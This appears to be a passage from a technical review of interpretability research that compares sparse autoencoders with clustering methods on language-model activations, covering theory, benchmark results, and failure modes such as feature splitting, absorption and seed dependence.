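Since ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, the latent with the largest encoder output has the smallest value on the left-hand side. That value is the squared distance from x to the centre w_i, minus a fixed allowance for that centre. K-means gives every centre the same allowance, so it assigns x to the nearest one. TopK lets the allowances differ and selects the k centres with the smallest values. Budd and colleagues prove that TopK autoencoders divide space in exactly the ways this rule can produce.

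So a researcher could treat each region as a cluster, and every activation vector would still belong to only one. But each region has a list of k latents, and regions can share latents. For example, the lists for all the regions of French text could include the same French latent, whereas a researcher can't tell what k-means clusters have in common from the numbers that identify them.

### Accuracy and reusable parts

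Budd and colleagues also describe the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder for a given set of regions and a given number of directions in each. It starts from the mean of the vectors in a region and adds their variation along the region's first principal components. This resembles k-means clustering with a separate PCA inside each cluster. If every additional direction adds a fixed penalty λ, the best number of directions for a region is the number of principal components with variance above λ. A region where the activations vary in many ways would therefore have more directions than one where they hardly vary.

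A sparse autoencoder cannot be more accurate than this on the same regions, because it also uses an affine function in each region but must build all of these functions from one shared dictionary. In a small test with 100 points drawn from three clusters in a plane, TopK autoencoders consistently had an error between those of k-means and k-means with one local direction per cluster. Clustered data favor the two cluster-based methods, so the test illustrates the theorem but is weak evidence about language models.

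The autoencoder loses accuracy, but its directions mean the same thing in different regions. Suppose a layer represents ten subject areas instead of two, and each forms a region. If French moves the activations more than anything else within each subject, local PCA would find the French direction ten times, once per region. Nothing in the model would link the ten copies, so a researcher would have to compare the directions to discover that they match. A sparse autoencoder can store the direction once and use it for every subject. However, if French has a slightly different effect in legal text than in recipes, the shared direction will fit both less well than two local ones.

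The theorem compares the methods when they have the same regions, which is not how anyone would compare them in practice. A thousand regions, each with a mean and ten directions, require 11,000 stored vectors, and Shafran and colleagues use mixtures of factor analyzers of this kind and size. An autoencoder with 11,000 latents stores as many vectors but can have far more regions. For a fixed number of stored vectors, either method could be more accurate, depending on whether the activations vary in the same directions everywhere.

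### When sparse features are recoverable

With more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists of strengths produce the same activation vector. Sparsity can single out the right one, and compressed sensing gives conditions under which it does:

- Only a few features are active on each input, so k is much smaller than n.
- The feature directions nearly preserve distances between sparse lists of strengths, which is the restricted isometry property described earlier.
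- The number of dimensions d is at least of the order of k ln(n/k). Random directions then have the second property with high probability.

The second condition fails in the pentagon, where two different sparse lists of strengths can give the same activation vector.

The third condition is surprisingly mild when few features are active:

| Features (n) | Active on an input (k) | k ln(n/k) |
|---|---|---|
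| 16,384 | 50 | 290 |
| 1 million | 50 | 495 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 841 |
| 1 million | 500 | 3,800 |

Having a thousand times as many features adds only about 350 to the required number of dimensions, but having ten times as many active features multiplies it by nearly eight. For comparison, Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. The numbers in the table leave out a constant factor, so a layer may need several times as many dimensions. Nobody knows k for a real language model, so we cannot conclude from these figures that its features are recoverable.

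The conditions also don't specify which decoder to use. Liu and colleagues raise this point about their own simulations with random directions, and it is one reason for the trained networks described earlier. With 1,024 features and 32 active, k ln(n/k) is about 111, and recovery in those networks got worse only below the threshold set by this formula. But training had adjusted their feature directions to suit the encoder, whereas a language model's training does nothing to make its features easy for a sparse autoencoder to recover.

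### Learning the dictionary

Compressed sensing assumes that the feature directions are known. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out in *From superposition to sparse codes* that they are unknown in a language model. A researcher has to learn both the directions and the strengths from the activations, and even if a layer meets all three conditions above, training is not guaranteed to find the right directions.

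The problem is solvable, at least in artificial data. Aharon and colleagues generated 1,500 vectors in 20 dimensions, each a weighted sum of three out of 50 random directions, and added varying amounts of noise. K-SVD recovered more of the 50 directions than two earlier algorithms did. Three directions can be chosen from 50 in 19,600 ways, so more than 92% of the combinations never appeared in the data. The data therefore could not have contained a cluster for every combination, but each direction contributed to about 90 of the vectors.

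*On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) studies when the dictionary that generated the data can be identified as a local minimum of the K-SVD objective. Such results help only if the algorithm starts close enough to the right dictionary, and a researcher studying a language model doesn't know that dictionary in advance.

Sparse autoencoders are also limited by their encoders, which apply one linear map and one simple nonlinearity. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such encoders cannot achieve the best possible recovery of features. A slower method that searches for the best code for each input can do better with the same dictionary, and so can an encoder with more layers. A sparse autoencoder may therefore learn the right direction for a feature but fail to activate the corresponding latent on some inputs where the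 feature is present.

### Methods between the two extremes

K-means restricts both the number of dictionary entries in a code and their weights. Relaxing these restrictions separately gives several intermediate methods.

| Method | What one input may use | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | One entry | 1 |
| Gain-shape vector quantisation | One entry | Free |
| Soft clustering | Several entries | Positive, adding up to 1 |
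| Overlapping clustering | Several entries | 1 for each |
| Subspace clustering | One group of directions | Free within the group |
| Group-sparse dictionary learning | A few groups of directions | Free within each group |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Up to k entries | Free |

Letting the single weight vary allows one entry to represent a feature at different strengths. The points (0.1, 0) and (1, 0) from the earlier example then use the same entry, with weights 0.1 and 1. K-SVD with k = 1 learns dictionaries of this kind. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) describes a signed version of k-means that also allows negative weights. This version assigns each vector to the entry with the largest absolute inner product, so opposite vectors share an entry. Neither method can represent two features on one input.

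Soft clustering gives each vector a degree of membership in several clusters, but these memberships add up to 1, whereas several features can be fully on at once. If the centroids are (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal memberships give the halfway point, (0.5, 0.5). No memberships that add up to 1 can give (1, 1), which is the vector produced when features in those two directions are both fully on.

Overlapping clustering reaches (1, 1) by adding both entries. It corresponds to the feature allocations of Broderick and colleagues. Klindt and colleagues offer some evidence that networks combine objects roughly in this way. They compared an image model's activation vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its vectors for separate pictures of each. Across ten such examples, the sums resembled the combined vectors more than a baseline would predict, but this was not true of the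 pixels. But in overlapping clustering a feature can only be on or off, so weak and strong features receive the same weight.

Subspace clustering still assigns each input to one group, but it replaces the centroid with a line, a plane or a larger subspace, and the input's vector can lie anywhere in it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a TopK autoencoder with a small dictionary and a low k to sort sentences of model reasoning into types, and describes this as subspace clustering in effect. But if k is above 1, a sentence can use latents for more than one type, so the groups can overlap.

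*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses subspace clustering to divide an autoencoder's dictionary of decoder directions into 512 or 768 groups. It keeps the groups that span at least about three dimensions, as candidates for sets of latents that together represent a single variable. Each latent belongs to one group, but an input can activate latents from many groups. This avoids the main limitation of clustering the inputs, which is that each input gets only one cluster.

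Groups of directions are useful when a feature is not a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that varies within a subspace of q dimensions and a code that may use only k < q dictionary entries for it. They prove that the number of entries the dictionary needs for an error of at most ε grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((q − k)/k). For a feature arranged in a circle, such as the months of the year, q is 2. With k = 1 and positive or negative weights, approximating every point on a circle of radius 1 takes 16 directions for an error of at most 0.1 and 158 for an error of at most 0.01. With k = 2, two directions reproduce the circle exactly.

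Their method therefore limits the number of active groups and lets several directions within a group vary together. In layer 8 of the language model Mistral-7B, 12 latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder contributed most to the representation of months. With the new method, two groups contributed most, and the average positions of the months within the main group formed a complete ring in calendar order. In comparisons on GPT-2 with matched budgets, the groups more accurately predicted from a few numbers which members of a family of concepts were present, but they reconstructed the activations less well.

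## How far clusters and sparse autoencoder latents overlap, and what each keeps

In the first comparison on a language model, sparse autoencoders and k-means differed surprisingly little in how well they reconstructed activations. Sparse autoencoders should do better because their codes are longer, and we might expect the gap to be large if a layer stores sums of many sparse features.

### How much variance clusters explain

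An informal experiment compared k-means with published sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 dimensions. The researcher grouped activations from layers 3 and 4 into about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, to match the number of latents in the autoencoders. The clusters explained between 72% and 87% of the variance. The better autoencoders explained 90% or more, but they used many latents for each token, while k-means used a single centroid.

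The first version of these results made the clusters look better. It reported that they explained up to 90% of the variance, and that only autoencoders with more than 100 active latents could match them. Explained variance is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x and x̄ is the mean activation vector. The researcher had forgotten to subtract x̄ in the denominator, which gave the clusters credit for reproducing the offset that all activations share. In a layer where the offset makes up 60% of the squared length, this mistake would turn a true score of 72% into 89%. In Pythia-70M the effect was only 3 to 8%. A bigger problem was that the autoencoders' scores came from a website that defined explained variance differently. The corrected figures use one definition for both methods.

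A second researcher, who had spotted the missing subtraction, could get only 60% on Pythia with separate code. On GPT-2, the same researcher found that 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an autoencoder with 32 active latents. An autoencoder with four active latents seemed to do about as well as the clusters. These were quick checks, and the researcher advised treating them with caution.

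The eight extra percentage points on GPT-2 required about 250 bits per token to record which 32 latents were active, while recording the nearest centroid took 12 bits. In the Pythia experiment, explained variance rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the number of active latents. The clusters, which use one entry per token, fell roughly on the same line. The first researcher concluded that the result was not evidence for or against sparse autoencoders.

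### What a high score leaves open

Clustering and sparse autoencoders can both explain most of the variance in activations, whether these are sums of features or form separate clusters. The example with topic, language and tense consisted entirely of sums of features, yet four clusters explained 98% of its variance. If activations instead formed a few thousand tight clusters with no shared features, an autoencoder could use one latent for each cluster and explain nearly all the variance.

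Data with neither clusters nor sparse features can also give a high score. Suppose activations follow a bell-shaped distribution in 512 dimensions, and one direction has 80% of the variance. Cutting the data into eight slices along that direction would explain about 77% of the total variance. This is an extreme case, but a few coordinates did dominate the activations in the language models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied.

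The researcher who ran the Pythia experiment later tried k-means on random data, and the clusters explained 70 to 85% of the variance, about the same as on the real activations. But the researcher had not checked the code and told readers not to trust the result. If the variance of the random data is spread evenly over 512 dimensions, information theory implies that 16,384 centroids leave a squared error on new vectors of at least 16,384^(−2/512), or 96%, of the variance. The clusters can then explain at most about 4%. The result could therefore hold only if the variance was concentrated in a few directions, or if the score was measured on the same vectors used to fit the clusters, where overfitting would raise it.

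The same limit shows that Pythia's activations are far from evenly spread. To test whether they have any structure beyond a few dominant directions, a researcher could run both methods on random vectors with the same mean, variances and correlations as the activations. Any advantage on the real activations would have to come from some other structure, which could still be either clusters or sparse sums.

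Even when activations are sums of sparse features, an autoencoder can reconstruct them well while missing most of those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all from the most common features.

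Even a small share of unexplained variance may matter. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on an easy and a hard feature, and the hard one accounted for only about 5% of the variance. The 13% that clusters missed in GPT-2 and the 5% that the autoencoder missed could each contain many features like that.

### Matching regions to latents

Explained variance is a measure of a whole dictionary. Rumbelow compared individual entries to see whether the regions of Exemplar Partitioning, which assigns each activation to its nearest stored exemplar, pick out the same tokens as sparse autoencoder latents. Both dictionaries were for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoder had 16,384 latents and came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models.

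The comparison used between 300,000 and 500,000 tokens and had four steps:

1. For each region, rank the tokens by the cosine similarity between their centred activation vectors and the region's mean, and keep up to 100 from the top.
2. For each latent, rank the tokens by how strongly they activate it, and again keep up to 100. Leave out latents that are active on fewer than 20 tokens.
3. For each region and latent, compute the F1 score, which is twice the number of tokens on both lists divided by the combined length of the lists.
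4. Match each region to the latent with which it has the highest F1 score, and each latent to its best region in the same way.

If both lists have 100 tokens, an F1 score of 0.3 means they share 30. Two unrelated lists of 100 tokens, drawn from 400,000, would almost always share none. Rumbelow counted a score above 0.5 as a strong match.

| Regions | Average F1 of a region's best match | Regions with a strong match | Latents with a strong match |
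|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.335 | 19.7% | 39 of 13,959 (0.28%) |
| 325 | 0.316 | 13.2% | 36 of 14,145 (0.25%) |
| 1,193 | 0.311 | 13.4% | 175 of 16,121 (1.1%) |
| 5,129 | 0.300 | 11.5% | 531 of 16,314 (3.3%) |
| 20,295 | 0.295 | 10.9% | 1,091 of 16,338 (6.7%) |

At best, about one region in five had a strong match. Larger dictionaries matched more latents, but a smaller share of their regions had a strong match. Using exemplars instead of region means gave slightly lower scores in most cases, and at the largest size only 3.9% of latents had a strong match.

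The percentages for latents in the top rows are low partly because those dictionaries have fewer regions than there are latents. Even if each of the 203 regions matched a different latent, only 1.5% of the latents would have a match. But the largest dictionary has more regions than there are latents, and 93% of the latents still had no strong match in it.

In that dictionary, about 2,200 regions had a strong match, but only 1,091 latents did, so many latents must have matched at least two regions. We would expect this if the partition had split one latent's inputs among several regions, but the test can't confirm it, because it ranks tokens by their similarity to a region's mean, whether or not they belong to the region. If two regions each share more than half of a latent's 100 top tokens, some of those tokens must be on both regions' lists, even though each token belongs to only one region.

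The test also uses only the highest-ranked tokens. Suppose a latent is active on 4,000 tokens and a region contains exactly those 4,000. If the two rankings were unrelated, their top 100 lists would share only two or three tokens, and the F1 score would be about 0.025. The rankings are likely to differ somewhat, because a latent usually responds more strongly to a longer activation vector, while cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. A region and a latent can also have the same top 100 tokens but differ on thousands of others.

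Low overlap shows that regions and latents are rarely interchangeable. A researcher who names a region after its most typical tokens usually won't have described any one latent, and we can't assume that a latent would have been the true feature. But Rumbelow warns that low overlap does not show that either method misses concepts the other finds, because the test compares only single pairs. One latent may correspond to several regions together, or one region to a combination of latents.

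### Predicting properties of texts

Another way to compare the methods is to measure how much information about an input each description keeps. Rumbelow used a test from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. The test has 35 yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a text is in a given language, whether a biography describes someone in a given profession, or whether a product review is positive. For each question, a linear classifier learns to predict the answer from the model's activations or from a description of them.

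For the regions, the classifier received the fraction of a text's tokens that fell into each one. With 203 regions it was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for a classifier that received the text's average activation vector. The first score is 82% of the second, which is the figure mentioned earlier. This proportion rose to 85% with 1,193 regions, 89% with 5,129 and 90.5% with 20,295.

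These proportions overstate how much the regions keep, because guessing would be right about half the time and so would reach 52% of the full accuracy. The 203 regions kept about 62% of the improvement over guessing, and the 20,295 regions kept about 80%. Even 62% is a lot, considering that the coarser partition reduces each vector of 2,304 numbers to one of 203 labels, which takes less than 8 bits.

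Each token belongs to only one region, but a text has up to 128 tokens, so its description can include many regions. The classifier can also combine regions, so if French is split among 50 of them, the classifier can detect French by giving all 50 a positive weight. High accuracy therefore shows that the regions retain information about a property, but not that any single region corresponds to it.

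Classifiers limited to a few entries come closer to testing that. For each question, they use the entries whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" texts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this version of the test on the 16,384-latent Gemma Scope autoencoder for the same layer.

| Entries used | 203 regions | Coordinates of the activation vector | 16,384 latents |
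|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.652 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.720 | 0.804 |
| 5 | 0.708 | 0.780 | 0.871 |
| All | 0.786 | 0.959 | not reported |

A single region predicted the answers about as well as a single coordinate of the raw activation vector, and a single latent did clearly better than both. With five entries, the regions did worse than both the latents and the raw coordinates. Chanin found that repeating the test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds usually changed its scores by less than 0.01, so noise cannot explain these gaps.

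Part of the latents' advantage may come from having 80 times as many entries to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a given concept by chance. But increasing the number of regions to 5,129 raised the accuracy of the best single region only from 0.641 to 0.661. This fits the earlier account of how finer partitions split features.

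The test includes only labelled properties, such as languages and professions. A region could match a feature that none of the 35 questions covers, and the model may not use a latent that predicts an answer well.

### Reconstructing activations from one region

Rumbelow reconstructed each activation vector by multiplying its region's direction by how far the vector extends along that direction, as in gain-shape vector quantisation, then adding the common centre. With 203 regions, this explained 53% of the variance using region means and 50% using exemplars.

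We can't compare these figures directly with the 72 to 87% for k-means on Pythia, because that work used a different model, thousands of clusters and a method that minimises squared error, which Exemplar Partitioning does not. Korznikov and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they trained autoencoders on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. One autoencoder had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active on each token, and explained 85% of the variance. When they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest, it still explained 58%. About 160 random directions therefore explained only slightly more variance than one well-chosen region, which is another reason not to use explained variance to measure how well a dictionary matches features.

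Another measure, from SAEBench, is based on the language model's error in predicting the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means it does no better than if the whole layer's output were zero. The regions scored 0.52 with means and 0.46 with exemplars. By this measure, the direction of one region carries about half of what the model needs from this layer, but we cannot tell from the score which features are in the missing half.

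### Changing one fact and leaving the others

Regions and latents differ most sharply when researchers try to edit a single property. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can separate different facts about the same thing, such as a city's continent and the language its people speak.

In one example, researchers give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace part of its activations with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part represents the continent, the model should output "Asia". They then make the same replacement with the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the part represents only the continent, the model should still output "French". The "cause" score is how often the targeted fact changes as intended, the "isolation" score is how often the other facts stay the same, and the disentanglement score is their average.

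In SAEBench's version, the facts are about cities and Nobel Prize winners. An algorithm learns from 7,000 examples which latents to copy from one name to the other, and the model then continues from the edited reconstruction. The test uses 3,000 new examples.

| Dictionary | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 regions, using means | 0.060 | 0.492 | 0.276 |
| 203 regions, using exemplars | 0.051 | 0.529 | 0.290 |
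| Gemma Scope, 16,384 latents | 0.655 | 0.736 | 0.696 |

The autoencoder's scores come from Chanin. Korznikov and colleagues obtained scores between 0.72 and 0.74 with their own trained autoencoders at the higher numbers of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a method that learns from examples which directions to edit, instead of taking them from a premade dictionary.

The regions scored lower than leaving the activations of "Paris" unedited would. Without an edit, the targeted fact would never change and the others would nearly always survive, for a score of about 0.5. The regions scored less because the model used a reconstruction that leaves out about half the variance, so it got the other facts wrong about half the time, regardless of what the edit was meant to do.

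The near-zero cause score probably follows from allowing only one region per token. Suppose "Paris" and "Tokyo" are in different regions. Each name's code has a single nonzero number, which has to represent the country, continent and language together. Copying the numbers for both regions turns Paris into Tokyo, and copying neither leaves Paris unchanged. Copying only the number for Tokyo's region adds Tokyo's direction to Paris's, while copying only the number for Paris's region removes Paris's direction and leaves the common centre. None of these edits changes the continent alone. The two names could also be in the same region, which is quite possible with only 203 regions. Copying then changes only the length of the reconstructed vector along one direction.

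Rumbelow ran this test only with 203 regions. A finer partition would reconstruct the activations better, so it would probably damage fewer of the other facts. But each name would still have a single region for all its facts, so the cause and isolation scores would be very unlikely to both be high.

In Chanin's controls, shuffling the decoder directions of the Gemma Scope autoencoder lowered its score from about 0.70 to 0.29. Each latent was still active on the same tokens but contributed the wrong direction. An autoencoder with random weights also scored 0.29. The regions therefore did no better on this test than dictionaries with meaningless directions. The reasons may differ, though, because the score averages cause and isolation scores, and different combinations of the two can have the same average.

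The regions' directions have some meaning, because they explain half the variance and a region's members often have something recognisable in common. RAVEL shows only that one region at a time cannot separate facts that occur together in the same activation vector. The autoencoder's higher score shows that its latents can largely separate such facts. It does not establish that each latent is a feature, because even an autoencoder with randomly fixed decoder directions scored about 0.6 in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues.

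## Why sparse autoencoder latents are an imperfect yardstick

Even with 20,295 regions, 93% of the autoencoder's latents had no strong match in Rumbelow's test. This counts against the regions only if the latents are the network's features. If they aren't, a region could match a feature exactly without strongly matching any latent, or strongly match a latent without matching any feature.

Only the overlap scores depend on this premise. The proof that a partition can't match overlapping features doesn't involve autoencoders, and RAVEL and the classification tests evaluate both methods against labelled facts.

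### Feature splitting

A small dictionary may have one latent for a property where a larger one has several, each covering part of it. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. In one with about 16,000 latents, they found two for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. They counted a property as split if adding one more latent to a classifier raised its F1 score by at least 0.03. Splits were more common in autoencoders with fewer active latents per token.

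Splitting alone can make a perfect cluster fail the matching test. Suppose a region contains exactly the words starting with L, and its 100 most typical tokens are half capitalised and half not. If the autoencoder has separate latents for the capitalised and uncapitalised words, neither latent's list can share more than 50 tokens with the region's, so the F1 score is at most 0.5, just short of a strong match.

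Clustering also splits features, but it cannot avoid doing so. In the example with topic, language and tense, separating the topics and tenses split French across four clusters. An autoencoder can keep one French latent and activate it alongside the latents for topic and tense.

But training may not favour that solution. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and use two for each object. A larger one could learn nine, one per combination, such as "blue square", and use only one for each object. If the colour and shape directions are orthogonal and both strengths are 1, the weights of the two separate latents add up to 2, while the combined latent has a weight of √2, or about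 1.41. The reconstruction is the same, so a penalty on the sum of the weights favours the nine combinations.

Those nine latents divide the objects exactly as nine clusters would. A set of 100 colours and 100 shapes would give 10,000 combinations, which would still fit in a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

### No dictionary size is the right one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness on autoencoders of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error, which fell if a latent added something the smaller dictionary lacked and rose if it duplicated something already there.

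Latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than usual, and the second-smallest's was 0.29 higher.

To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 entries to describe 49,152 latents, and used about four for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

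This is good evidence that the directions have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that the network has no separate feature for Einstein. If the network had such a feature, and its direction lay near those for scientists and Germany, the second autoencoder could break that direction down in the same way. The parts also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

Clustering has no canonical size either. Rumbelow got from 203 to 20,295 regions for one layer, depending on the threshold. A tree of clusters at least shows which large cluster each small one came from, whereas researchers have to work out how the latents of separately trained autoencoders correspond.

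### Absorption

Splitting leaves latents that are easy to recognise, but it is harder to notice a related fault, in which a latent appears to detect a feature but is inactive on some inputs that have it. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear classifier trained on the activations recognised its first letter.

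A different latent, which responds to forms of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

The researchers then removed each latent's contribution in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct first letter fell. On "short", removing the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. But removing it had little effect once they had deleted the part of its direction along "starts with S". The latent for "short" had therefore taken over signalling that the word starts with S, which the researchers call absorption.

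They reproduced it with artificial activations made from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features when they were independent. They then made one specific feature active only when a more general one was, just as "short" occurs only when "starts with S" does. The general feature's latent stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent came to represent the sum of both features' directions. Because the general feature was active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, the general feature's latent failed to activate on a fifth of the inputs that contained its feature.

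The cause is the same saving as with the blue square: one latent with a weight of 1.41 replaces two with a total of 2. Superposition plays no part, since four features fit easily in 50 dimensions. For these two features, the result is a partition:

| Features present | Latents active without absorption | Latents active with absorption | Cluster (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | First |
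| "Starts with S" only | General | General | Second |
| Both, as in "short" | General and specific | Specific | Third |

With absorption, each latent fires on exactly the members of one cluster, and the specific latent points in the same direction as the third cluster's centroid. A region and a latent could therefore match perfectly even though neither corresponds to "starts with S", so high overlap does not prove that there is a feature, just as low overlap does not prove a failure.

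Clustering has a more severe form of absorption. Once "short" has its own cluster, no other cluster can contain it, whatever features it shares with other words. In an autoencoder, absorption affects features that form a hierarchy, but independent features can still be active together.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

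### The wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder can also learn mixed directions because the researcher allows too few active latents, as in the earlier test with five features. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions and strength 1, and the second is on for 80% of the inputs where the first is on. If only one latent may be active, a dictionary with the two correct directions has an average squared error of 0.8 on those inputs, because it misses one feature whenever both are on. A single latent halfway between the two directions has an average error of 0.1, so training to reduce the error favours the mixture.

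In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested this on 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder that allowed 11 active latents learned the features exactly. One that allowed five learned mixtures of features, with a mean squared error of 2.73. An autoencoder built with the correct directions and limited to five active latents had a higher error, 4.88, so a researcher choosing between these two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

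The mixtures follow the correlations between features. A latent includes a positive amount of features that tend to occur with its own feature and a negative amount of features that tend not to. In the researchers' example, the latent for French poetry could include a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Allowing too many active latents (18) also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct.

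K-means always allows exactly one active entry per input, which is too few whenever inputs have several active features. A researcher who suspects that an autoencoder allows too few active latents can raise the number and train again. Raising K in k-means only adds clusters for more combinations of features.

An autoencoder with the right number of active latents may still merge correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that this happens when the autoencoder has fewer latents in total than there are features, and that it gets worse as the number of latents falls. They consider it almost certain that autoencoders for language models have too few latents in this sense. As shown earlier, the difference between two cluster centroids can also mix correlated features.

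### Different seeds, different latents

If latents were the network's features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights.

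The researchers paired the latents one to one, choosing the pairing that gave the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. Across nine autoencoders with different seeds, about 35% of each autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the others. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

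The unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another would find. Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small autoencoders trained on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common.

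Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that reappear across seeds account for most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones each have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of unstable latents reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. Two autoencoders can represent the same subspace with different latents, just as different pairs of perpendicular axes can describe the same plane.

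Clusters also vary from run to run. In Rumbelow's five builds from reordered text, matched regions had average cosine similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on their stability score. We can't tell from these figures whether regions are more stable than latents, because an average doesn't give the share of regions above 0.7. Neighbouring regions in a fine partition also tend to point in similar directions, so a region could have a fairly high cosine similarity with a neighbour of its true counterpart.

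One practical advantage of the regions is that a researcher can set aside the least reliable ones without building a second dictionary. The stability score comes from a single build, and its rank correlation with actual stability is about 0.68. Paulo and Belrose had to train several autoencoders to find the unstable latents.

Seed dependence also makes Rumbelow's overlap figures hard to judge. We would need to know what fraction of one autoencoder's latents have a strong match in another autoencoder that differs only in its seed. If about 40% did, even a method as good as a second autoencoder would leave most latents unmatched.

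### Random networks and random directions

A good test of an interpretation method is whether it gives worse results on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. As a control, they fed trained models fresh random noise in place of each token.

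For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the latent, then used that explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated it. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models.

The latents did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread grew in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. These latents are easy to explain and reflect a real property of the input, but the network didn't learn to represent that property.

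Clustering would probably do no better on this control. As with Elman's network, the activations for a word's occurrences should stay fairly close together even without training, forming clusters that are easy to name. The annotators' 87% for BERT's clusters would therefore be more informative if compared with a figure for a randomly initialized BERT.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on explanations (0.87 against 0.90) and on classifiers using a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

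A cosine of 0.8 still leaves considerable room for learning. Within that limit, a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The result shows that these tests can't distinguish accurate directions from rough ones, but it doesn't show that the latents learned nothing.

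### Synthetic activations with known features

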